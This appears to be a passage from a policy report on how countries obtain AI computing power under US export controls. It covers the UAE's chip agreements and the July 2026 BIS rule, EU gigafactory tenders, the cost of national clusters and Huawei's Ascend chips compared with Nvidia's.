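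American companies build or rent the data centres and arrange their own chip supply, with the order history and volume that a small government lacks. Microsoft alone has committed $15.2 billion to the UAE for 2023 to 2029, according to a promotional article in Khaleej Times, *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026).

The host country also invests in the United States. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund for AI, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Core42, the cloud division of the Emirati AI company G42, is building computing capacity in New York State.

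Alignment also brings security conditions. The UAE agreed to remove Huawei equipment, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). In February 2026, G42 announced that it intended to develop a system to track its chips cryptographically and check who uses them. Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that this would let American policymakers see whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly. G42 volunteered for it, and Helberg called it a pilot for a possible model elsewhere. A host that adopts the same system will let a foreign government monitor how its data centres are used.

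In return, the host expects faster or easier licensing and some of the computing capacity. It has to negotiate for that capacity, because an American company that builds in Abu Dhabi, for example, has no general duty to sell to Emiratis. When the American and Emirati governments discussed letting the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, press reports put the share for the Emirati company G42 at about a fifth, with the rest going to American companies.

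The argument depends on both sides having something to lose. Microsoft has expensive buildings in the UAE, American AI laboratories want Emirati capital, and the US military uses bases there. Soliman describes "a genuine lock-in effect" between the large American cloud companies and the Gulf. This is plausible, but the two sides' stakes change as projects advance. The host loses bargaining power once it has paid for a data centre's power station, because it can't take that investment back. The UAE keeps some bargaining power through investment pledged over ten years, because it could slow its payments if the chips stopped coming.

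The partner country also has to limit its dealings with China, and many countries trade more with China than with the United States. Supporters can reply that the limits on the UAE have been milder than this suggests. Helberg testified that the UAE has worked to address American concerns about particular transactions. G42 has sold its interests linked to Huawei, but the state funds Adia and Mubadala still invest in China. The restrictions have mainly affected the companies that want chips. Those companies do lose business, since Chinese AI developers are among the customers most eager to rent chips abroad.

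### The Emirati agreement, from framework to chips

In May 2025, around the time of President Trump's visit, the UAE and the United States agreed a framework for AI cooperation and announced a "UAE-US AI Campus" near Abu Dhabi. The campus is meant to hold data centres drawing up to five gigawatts. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

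Officials and newspapers often confuse the two. For instance, the Emirati AI minister put the cost of a five-gigawatt "Stargate" at more than $30 billion, one and a half times the spring 2025 forecast (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*).

Far less has been completed than either total. *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an executive of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building the data centres, said two 100-megawatt buildings had gone up within about a year of the announcement. He said installation was under way inside them and that he expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. The two buildings would make up 4% of the planned campus. In late October The National reported that the 200 megawatts were still expected that year, but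 that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed and that everything beyond that phase was still only planned.

The campus's size also strains the UAE's main advantage, its electricity supply. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres used about three. At full load, the one-gigawatt Stargate facility would use nearly three times as much as all those data centres, and the full campus would add a quarter to national consumption. After Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, Reuters reported that planners were reworking the campus into a network of smaller sites. Each site would need its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling.

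Chips have arrived more slowly than headlines in May 2025 suggested. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to G42, and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. G42's maximum is about 7% of the 500,000 chips a year under discussion six months earlier. A first batch of advanced chips had arrived in the UAE by early May 2026, according to the ambassador.

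### The July 2026 rule

The UAE's terms improved sharply on 10 July 2026, when the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved it from group D:4, where it had needed a licence for AI chips, to A:5, the group for close partners. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, notes that A:5 includes Japan and South Korea. Semafor reports that no other Middle Eastern state has this status.

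For AI chips, though, BIS treated the UAE differently from Japan, keeping the licence requirement for the country as a whole and exempting recipients by name.

| Recipient in the UAE | Access to controlled chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence, with no end date |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence, with no end date |
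| G42 and Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence needed, unless BIS adds the company to the approved list |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. An Emirati bank or the national oil company therefore still needs a licence for its own servers. Either could ask BIS for approval, and the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* disputes press reports that military goods, satellites and advanced computing hardware are licence-free for the whole country, and stresses that BIS must approve recipients by name.

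Controls on particular uses and users also still apply after approval, including the November 2026 licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

BIS changed the regulation's text to exempt approved recipients for the less powerful class of controlled chips. For the more powerful class, according to Mondaq, the exemption as published in July rested on BIS's introductory statement about how it would enforce the existing requirement. Companies can rely on such a statement in practice, but an agency can revise it more easily than a regulation.

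Even the regulation offers limited protection. US law exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose an export rule, take comments and delay its start. BIS put the July rule into effect four days before formally publishing it, and could withdraw the rule's privileges just as fast.

In the rule, BIS gave several reasons for the UAE's favorable treatment, including Emirati investment, trade, export enforcement and help in the American war against Iran. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* links the treatment more directly to the war. Emirati forces carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. After the war began, Emirati officials went to the White House to lobby again for better status. The UAE's case supports the claim that Washington rewards useful partners, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary host country can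 expect in return for land and a tax break.

### April 2027 and the demand to become American

G42 and Core42 received approval for 270 days from 10 July 2026, and the rule sets the end date as 6 April 2027. BIS explains in the rule's introduction that the two companies will have to apply to keep their status if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. Under the binding note in the regulation, however, approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, even for a company that has become American. BIS allows itself 30 days to decide and five more to notify, so G42 would be wise to apply by about 2 March 2027.

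Nobody outside the US government seems to know what becoming a US company would take. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) lists several possibilities: registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting the most sensitive parts under a separate American-controlled board. Export-control specialists told the outlet that they had never seen such a clause. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority interest. People familiar with the discussions told the Hindustan Times that Emirati officials have also indicated that American investors would own most of the company. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to seek renewal rather than restructure.

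Forcing G42 into American ownership would undercut the strategy. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and companies in the Middle East and Africa, promising them as much control over their data as if they owned the whole system. The UAE would still have its data centres and chips, but its leading AI company would be subject to US law, and American warrants would reach the data it held abroad. G42 could then hardly keep making that promise.

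This is the best evidence for the objection that conditions can tighten after the host has spent its money. The UAE agreed to the framework in May 2025 and began building. The nationality clause appeared 14 months later, with a deadline long before anyone could finish a five-gigawatt campus. Defenders of the agreement can answer that a renewable approval is still better than the single licence G42 had before, and that the UAE has some influence because Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and want it to keep getting chips. The deadline also does not apply to the eight American companies or Emirati government agencies. If G42's approval lapsed, the UAE would lose easy access to chips for its own AI company, but the foreign-run part of the campus would keep operating.

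Some of the favour may depend on the present administration. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser, and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Before the November 2026 congressional elections, Democrats said they would investigate the chip approvals if they won control of Congress. Soliman thinks a full reversal is unlikely because American companies are now so invested in the Gulf. Defence ties also predate the present administration, since the Biden administration named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, but it still limited Emirati chip purchases for fear that the technology would leak to China.

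### Saudi Arabia and India

Saudi Arabia has tried much the same approach with less success. The kingdom runs most of its AI programme through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025, Humain received approval for as many chips as G42. Since then the UAE has gained a standing place in the regulations, while Saudi Arabia has a licence that the US government can revoke for a particular product or user. Park says such access may be "ephemeral".

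EnterpriseAM's experts suggest several reasons for the gap. The UAE has the higher defence status, signed its framework six months earlier, and hosts a BIS export control officer who works with local authorities against illegal resale. It is unclear whether Humain has a comparable arrangement. Links with China are a weaker explanation, because both countries have them. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, but Washington has not publicly said that this counted against the kingdom.

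Park suggests that American officials trust the UAE partly because they can watch chips there. If so, a country that cannot offer a trillion dollars could still improve its position by hosting a BIS officer and otherwise making its enforcement easier to inspect. The licensing policy for Malaysia and the four other countries added in November 2026 also rewards such cooperation.

India relied more on commercial incentives. It has been in group A:5 for years, after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016, so an ordinary buyer there can import controlled chips without a destination licence. Indian governments did not need to negotiate a special status and could concentrate on attracting companies through tax and land terms. In its February 2026 budget, for example, the national government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve cloud customers worldwide from Indian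 data centres. India also funds a public pool of GPUs for its own researchers and start-ups.

India's position is the more secure of the two because it rests on a general status rather than a list of named companies. But the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put India in the middle tier, with a national cap on chips, even though it belongs to Country Group A:5.

### The American AI Exports Program

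The US government also wants to sell AI abroad and has a programme for countries that would rather buy a finished system than assemble one. Trump ordered the creation of this programme, the American AI Exports Program, in July 2025. In March 2026 the Commerce Department's export-promotion agency, the International Trade Administration, invited groups of American-led companies to propose "full-stack" packages. Each package combines chips and servers, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries.

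There are two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium covers every layer and keeps a standard package ready for any suitable buyer. An "on-demand" consortium forms around one opportunity and supplies only the layers the deal needs, which lets smaller companies take part. The Secretary of Commerce selects the consortia after consulting other departments, including State and Energy.

A ministry with few engineers may find this attractive, because it can deal with one seller that already has Washington's approval. The analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, though critical of American policy, agrees that such packages could make purchasing much simpler. But a country that buys its models, security software and applications together with its chips will find it harder to change any of them later. Selection also does not remove the need for an export licence, because Trump's order requires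 the packages to comply with export controls.

The Fudan paper contrasts the programme with a draft BIS rule that leaked in the same month. The rule would have treated purchases below 1,000 GB300 chips lightly and required prior government approval for larger ones. For more than 200,000 chips under a single company, the host government would have had to give security assurances and make "matching investment" in the American AI industry. BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, and a White House official said it did not reflect the president's views. Still, its terms for the largest purchases closely resemble what the UAE did. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, worried that the administration meant to use such licences as leverage over allies rather than for security.

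Some governments have put chip purchases into trade deals. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to align its technology security requirements with American ones, and the United States undertook to try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place. The deal gives European buyers little to enforce, because the United States promised only to try. Declaring an intention to buy also doesn't get a buyer chips from Nvidia any sooner.

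### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the broadest of these arrangements, is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The European Commission signed for the European Union in June 2026, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington think tank. Paraguay joined in October, bringing the total to at least 26. ABC Color also lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama among the participants.

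Members expect different things from Pax Silica. The Carnegie Endowment found that the Indian press at first presented it mainly as a semiconductor grouping, and that some observers saw it as a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the supply chain. The State Department has consistently described it as an AI initiative. The projects Helberg named in June 2026 were modest: $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines. IANS's *AI security* (2026) quotes him describing the group's flexibility as a strength.

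On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other members: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They affirmed that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a shared task and resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed on subjects such as supply chain cooperation and security. The full text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), contains no chip allocation, no promise of licences and no procedure for a member that loses access.

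The signature gave Singapore little protection. Four days after the ceremony, BIS added it to the destinations that need a licence for controlled chips, even though Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and had signed everything the United States had asked members to sign.

That episode still partly supports the case for alignment. BIS spared data centres in Singapore whose operators have American parents, so a host that had filled its sites with American cloud companies would have kept most of its supply. Singaporean companies buying chips for themselves were not exempt. Hosting American companies therefore seems a stronger strategy than diplomatic alignment alone, at least for a government that mainly cares whether chips keep arriving on its territory. A government that wants its own companies to hold the chips has to seek approvals like G42's, which expire.

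## The case for nationally owned computing built on imported chips

Many governments accept that their chips will be American but want to own and run the computing clusters themselves. The owner decides who uses a cluster and for what purpose. The data stay under the country's own law, and the cluster keeps running if a foreign cloud company leaves or has to stop serving the country.

### What the owners want

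European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2025 that "a European AI is essential for our future independence," according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU pursues this mainly through EuroHPC JU, a joint body that the EU and participating states use to buy supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives a commercial reason as well as a political one: companies and public administrations will not move their most sensitive work to a facility unless they are certain that their data and models will not be subject to other countries' laws.

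Some governments also worry about the answers their citizens get from foreign models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 contradicted the South Korean government's position by describing ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which spurred Korean efforts to build national models. Other governments have more practical aims, such as the Swiss canton of Ticino, which adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. Apertus is well behind the best models, but the adapted version translates these documents better than a Meta model, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

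Few supporters claim that ownership makes a country self-sufficient. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions, rather than as complete self-sufficiency. Supporters disagree more about how much foreign involvement is tolerable. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI association, wanted the EU to exclude any consortium dominated by a large non-European cloud company.

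### The Sovereign AI Index

CNAS launched an index of government-backed AI projects in April 2026 and updated it in August. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts a project if a government explicitly ties it to national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into domestic compute, models or data. By mid-2026 the index held 185 projects (184 by CNAS's other count) in 67 countries and the EU, up from one in January 2023. Infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes that give researchers computing time, makes up 59% of all projects in the index and 80% of those that governments launched in the first half of 2026.

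The money is much more concentrated than the projects. The top ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, and 40% of the countries have just one project. CNAS warns that its totals mix announced intentions, signed contracts and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish them. So the totals are a poor measure of how much hardware anyone has bought.

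The definition also doesn't require national ownership. The index includes Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud, which the American company Oracle operates with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. It also includes a University of Cape Town cluster that depends on British and Canadian public funds and has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million. Both give local users computing power at home, but neither is a clear case of a country owning and running machines with its own money.

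Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS reports that the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, but such projects can still run on imported chips.

### The European Union's supercomputers and gigafactories

The EU already has publicly owned supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has the capacity of about 24,000 H100s. It ranked fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). That ranking is a weak measure of Europe's position in AI because it is based on high-precision scientific calculations and the big AI companies seldom enter their clusters. Another large machine, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

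The EU's much larger plan, for AI "gigafactories", involves little public ownership. Private consortia will finance, build and run up to seven of them, and public authorities will buy computing time. EuroHPC JU estimates that each will cost at least €4–5 billion.

| | Medium gigafactory (up to four) | Large gigafactory (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in phase one | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
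| EU money in phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum size in phase two | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Further EU money in phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. If all seven go ahead, phase one will bring at least 220,000 H100-equivalents and phase two at least 600,000. The first phase of a medium gigafactory would only be about the size of JUPITER. Consortia may build with newer chips, and about 7,300 B300s would meet the minimum for that phase, measured by TPP.

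None of this capacity exists yet. The 77 groups that expressed interest in 2025 proposed buying at least three million GPUs, according to BeBeez, but those proposals were non-binding. The EU had planned to choose the winners by the end of 2025, but it did not open the call until 30 July 2026. It first set a deadline of 12 November, then moved it to 3 December for large facilities and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable and said member states had asked for it to arrange financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). EuroHPC JU has since extended the deadline for large facilities again, to 30 December, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports. Awards are expected in early 2027 and winners have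 up to 18 months to set up, so the first gigafactory may not open until the second half of 2028.

Much of the money is uncertain too. The EU has committed €1 billion, and the other €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027, which governments haven't agreed on. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports that planned public support, including national money, has fallen from €20 billion to €10 billion. The EU's contribution also can't exceed 17% of what a consortium spends on computing infrastructure, which excludes buildings, staff and electricity. To receive the full €1 billion, a large gigafactory would have to spend at least €5.9 billion on computing infrastructure, more than the EU's rough estimate for a whole facility.

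Potential bidders doubt that they can find enough customers. Few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to industry experts cited in Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The tender splits only the time that public authorities buy, between development platforms and ready-made AI services, so the same experts are mistaken when they object that it splits capacity equally between training and use. Their concern about demand is harder to dismiss. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes Deutsche Telekom as wary of the economics, although Telefónica, Orange and Telia have all joined consortia.

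The access rules are a compromise between independence and the need for paying customers. Europeans must control the company that leads each consortium, and that company's staff or the host's must run the critical systems from within the EU. But American cloud companies may rent large blocks of capacity and resell it on their own terms, largely outside the tender's sovereignty conditions. A public oversight body must still approve any access agreement with a non-European entity that raises security concerns, and end-user screening also covers the cloud companies' customers. KI Bundesverband got European leadership of the consortia, but not the strict exclusion it asked for.

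### South Korea, India and the United Kingdom

South Korea has by far the largest announced order. In October 2025 Nvidia said the country would receive more than 260,000 of its GPUs. Most are for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, and up to 50,000 are for government programmes. The government's first purchase was about 13,000 chips, which three Korean cloud companies agreed to install and operate. The state pays for machines that domestic companies run, and in return gets capacity for universities, start-ups and its national model project.

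The planned national AI computing centre shows how hard it can be to combine public control with private money. The government twice invited bids in 2025 for a joint company in which public bodies would hold 51%, and nobody bid. A consortium led by Samsung SDS proposed a site in the south-west only after the government reduced the public share to below 30%. The plan was for 15,000 GPUs by 2028.

Korean-owned chips are already in use. The CNAS index describes A.X K1, a model from a consortium led by SK Telecom. Public grants supported the project, but SK Telecom bought the chips itself. It trained the model on Nvidia H200s for about 73 days, starting with 1,024 chips and ending with 1,536, then published the parameters for anyone to use.

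Even less of India's pool is publicly owned. Under the IndiaAI Mission, launched in 2024, private Indian data-centre companies bid to supply GPU time at fixed prices, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The Carnegie Endowment describes the mission's purpose as raising living standards and reducing inequality through domestic AI. By late 2025 the government counted about 38,000 GPUs in the pool, at an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour. That count includes promised capacity. When the government announced the first 18,700 or so GPUs in January 2025, only about 10,000 were ready.

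Beyond the pool, India added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026, including one of the country's largest AI clusters. It now has 11 projects, more than any other country in the CNAS index. The pool costs the government little to start because the providers buy the hardware. But a provider can put its chips to other uses when the contract ends, which matters more when rental prices are rising.

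Britain's Isambard-AI comes closest to the original idea of a public machine for public purposes. The University of Bristol runs it, the government paid £225 million for it, and its 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips went into full service in July 2025. Researchers apply for time and don't pay for it. The government plans to expand its public AI research computing twentyfold by 2030, but most of that expansion is still a target.

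| Programme | Announced or contracted | Known to be installed |
|---|---|---|
| EU supercomputers | Alice Recoque, due in 2027 | JUPITER, about 24,000 H100-equivalents, and several smaller machines |
| EU gigafactories | At least 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase one | None |
| South Korea | More than 260,000 GPUs, up to 50,000 of them for government programmes | 1,536 H200s in the A.X K1 project alone |
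| India | About 38,000 GPUs in the subsidised pool | About 10,000 in January 2025, more since |
| United Kingdom | Twentyfold expansion by 2030 | 5,448 GH200s in Isambard-AI |

The installed column is a minimum for South Korea and India, where private companies own most of the hardware.

### How governments buy compute over several years

The simplest contract is an outright purchase. In *Acquisition, delivery, installation & hardware and software maintenance of "NLAIF" AI-optimised supercomputer* (2026), EuroHPC JU sought one supplier to deliver, install and maintain a machine that EuroHPC JU will own, for the Dutch AI Factory. A public owner can give the whole machine to one project, but it also bears the risk that the chips will age faster than expected or stand idle.

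A framework contract sets general terms for several years, so the buyer doesn't have to order everything at once. In the gigafactory programme, EuroHPC JU will sign one with each winning consortium, then place specific orders under it as money becomes available. The first order starts the 18-month set-up period. Once the facility passes a technical audit, public authorities make regular payments for five years. If phase two is funded, the consortium has 12 months to install the remaining chips.

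This staged delivery means buyers don't have to commit in 2027 to a chip for 2030. Bidders must give detailed plans for the first phase but only a credible roadmap for the second. They must also quote prices for each type of chip, which EuroHPC JU will adjust for performance so that a unit of computing work in phase two costs no more than in the original offer. If a new chip does twice the work of an old one, the consortium can charge up to twice as much for an hour on it. The clause protects the public buyer from price rises but doesn't guarantee it a share of the savings from better chips.

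Governments that promise to buy computing time give a consortium expected revenue to show its bank. Open Future points out that the EU's regulation also allowed direct contributions to hardware costs, but that EuroHPC JU chose guaranteed purchases. Taxpayers lose little if a consortium fails to build, because payments start only when the facility works. However, the government gives up much of the control an owner would have. If it needs an exceptionally large block of chips to train a model, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to free them up.

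Leasing also spreads the cost, and it makes regular replacement easier because old chips go back to the lessor at the end of the term. But the lessor still owns the hardware. A government that leases from a foreign company therefore gives up the certainty that nobody else can take the machines away, which is part of why it wanted a national cluster.

Whichever contract it chooses, a government needs a plan for replacing the chips. Owners commonly spread the cost over five years, and the gigafactory payments last that long. If chips keep improving at recent rates, new ones will by then do many times the work of the old ones. An owner can replace a fifth of its cluster every year, which keeps the average age down but mixes several generations of chips. It would then have to request deliveries, and possibly export licences, every year. Alternatively, it can replace everything at once and have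 a uniform cluster for large training runs.

### What an hour on a national cluster costs

The cost of a GPU-hour depends heavily on how much people use the cluster. For a government that buys its own machines, it is roughly:

cost per used hour = purchase price ÷ (hours of useful life × share of hours used) + staff and power per used hour

A national cluster of 10,000 GPUs, each about as powerful as an H100, would cost about €300 million at the price implied by the EU tender. To draw its full €200 million subsidy in phase one, a large gigafactory has to spend at least €1.18 billion on computing infrastructure. At the minimum size, that is about €29,000 per H100-equivalent, rounded up here to €30,000. This price is derived from a subsidy limit, not a seller's quotation, but it is recent and includes servers and networking.

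Five years is 43,800 hours, so the hardware costs €0.68 an hour if every chip is always busy. If the chips are used only half the time, the cost rises to €1.37 per hour of use.

The tender provides for 150 megawatts of power for 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 kilowatts each with cooling. At an assumed €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that adds €0.15 per chip for each hour of use. A staff of 100 at an assumed €100,000 each costs €10 million a year. This cost is the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so low use also raises the staff cost per hour of use.

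| Share of hours used | Hardware | Staff | Power | Total per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €0.76 | €0.13 | €0.15 | €1.04 |
| 70% | €0.98 | €0.16 | €0.15 | €1.29 |
| 50% | €1.37 | €0.23 | €0.15 | €1.75 |
| 25% | €2.74 | €0.46 | €0.15 | €3.35 |

A drop in use from 70% to 50% adds €0.46 to the hourly cost, about three times as much as doubling the electricity price. If the government replaces the chips after three years, the hourly cost at 70% use rises from €1.29 to €1.94.

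These figures leave out the building and loan interest, so the true cost is higher. The EU estimates that a gigafactory of 75,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost €4–5 billion, which is around €50,000 per H100-equivalent. Isambard-AI cost a similar amount, about £41,000 per chip. Spread over five years at 70% use, €50,000 comes to €1.63 an hour.

India's users pay an average of 65 rupees, a little over 60 euro cents in late 2025, which is much less than any of these totals. The Indian average mixes strong and weak chips, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the price depends on the subsidy.

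Keeping 10,000 GPUs busy is hard. SK Telecom's 73-day training run used at most 2.7 million GPU-hours, assuming all 1,536 chips ran from the first day. A 10,000-GPU cluster provides 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, so a country could complete a training run of that size every month and use only 37% of its cluster. Experiments, failed runs and public services would use more. But a government that bases its cluster's size on national ambition before counting its users can easily end up near the bottom of the table.

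### Whether ownership protects supply

Ownership protects a cluster already running, such as the one in Bristol, but does not secure future chip deliveries. CNAS argues that national data centres reduce a country's reliance on American cloud companies but only move its exposure to another layer of American technology. It finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China being wholly independent of the United States in the near term.

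National ownership can even make supply less certain in the five countries that BIS added to its list in November 2026. The Malaysian state of Sarawak, for example, launched a sovereign AI project in the first half of 2026. If its government bought controlled chips for a public cluster today, the supplier would need a licence. American cloud companies are exempt from that requirement, so the rule favours the kind of foreign operator that a national owner is trying not to depend on.

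European owners don't need a destination licence, but their facilities could still be subject to the control on Chinese customers. The 12 million TPP threshold is about 3% of a medium gigafactory's first phase. The consortium's supplier will want to know who the customers are and who owns them. However, the EU tender requires the facility's operational data to be inaccessible to certain foreign authorities, and it cites export restrictions as an example of the demands this covers. A consortium may be able to satisfy both the supplier and the tender with general information about its customer checks, but it would be wise to settle this before ordering chips. A cluster that serves only ministries and universities should have less trouble because it has few customers to identify.

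Buying "sovereign" equipment also doesn't guarantee control over it. Yew and colleagues compare today's sellers of sovereign AI to the American and British companies that held exclusive rights to Middle Eastern oil in the twentieth century and weakened the host states' authority. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, since the oil companies came for a resource the host already had, whereas Nvidia brings the resource with it. Their warning applies best to a government that buys a complete system and relies on the seller to maintain it. The EU tries to limit this dependence by asking gigafactories to run on European-controlled software within four years of opening, and it encourages them to consider European-designed chips in phase two.

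Supporters of ownership can reply that they never promised independence from Nvidia. If Washington stops deliveries, a country that owns its chips has several years to find other suppliers or negotiate. Much of the computing a state needs doesn't require the latest chips. Ticino's translation service, for example, will keep running on old hardware. CNAS itself concludes that for most economies sovereignty means choosing which dependencies to accept, and a government can reasonably prefer one where a cutoff would do harm slowly.

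Governments are also trying to make future chip deliveries more secure. The European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactory consortia access to hardware, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The letters may help the consortia in the manufacturers' queue, but they can't replace an export licence.

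The reply is convincing for public services whose demand grows slowly, and for research that can use older chips. It is much weaker for a country that wants to train models close to the best, because its cluster would fall behind within a year or two of a cut-off. It also holds only if the country already has its machines. JUPITER and Isambard-AI could keep running if further exports were refused, but a gigafactory that hasn't opened, or a Malaysian cluster still waiting for its first licence, would have no chips to run.

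## The case for chips outside American control

A government that owns its data centre still needs American approval for the next delivery of chips. Supporters of non-American chips argue that this dependence ends only when a country can buy from suppliers whose sales the United States can't block, or from so many suppliers that losing one does little harm. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said his country doesn't want merely to consume technology developed overseas, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*.

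A country can get chips from China, its own chip designers or Nvidia's American rivals. China's chips are the hardest for Washington to stop, but China has few to spare. The other chips are subject to the same American rules as Nvidia's, usually because they are made with American technology.

### Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, sells AI chips under the name Ascend. The table converts speeds listed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* into total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses. The figures for the H200 and B300 come from the National Law Review commentary cited earlier.

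| Chip | Release | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 54,000 | 8 |
| Nvidia R200 (Vera Rubin) | Late 2026 | 140,000 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 56,000 | 14.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 112,000 | 38.4 |

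Huawei's 950DT has about half the TPP of Nvidia's H200, 15% of the B300's and less than 6% of the R200's. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, it will sell a chip in 2028 about as powerful as the one Nvidia sold in late 2025. The figures for the 960 and later chips are plans, and those for the 980 are preliminary.

Tom's Hardware describes a wider gap, expecting the 960DT to be half as fast as an H200. This is because it puts the H200 at four quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, twice what the chip's TPP implies. The higher number probably assumes a shortcut that Nvidia's chips can use when half the entries in a table are zero. Without the shortcut, the two chips are about equally fast.

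TPP also overstates Huawei's disadvantage on some tasks, such as generating text. A chip running a language model has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each new token, so memory bandwidth often limits speed more than arithmetic does. Huawei's 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of the B300 and five-sixths that of the H200.

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its Atlas clusters will join up to 15,488 chips and perform 120 quintillion operations a second, apparently on 4-bit numbers. On paper, about 3,400 Nvidia R200s would match that. The extra chips use a lot of electricity, which Tom's Hardware expects will make Huawei less competitive wherever buyers can get Nvidia or AMD chips. A country with surplus hydropower might accept the higher power use more readily than one with a weak grid.

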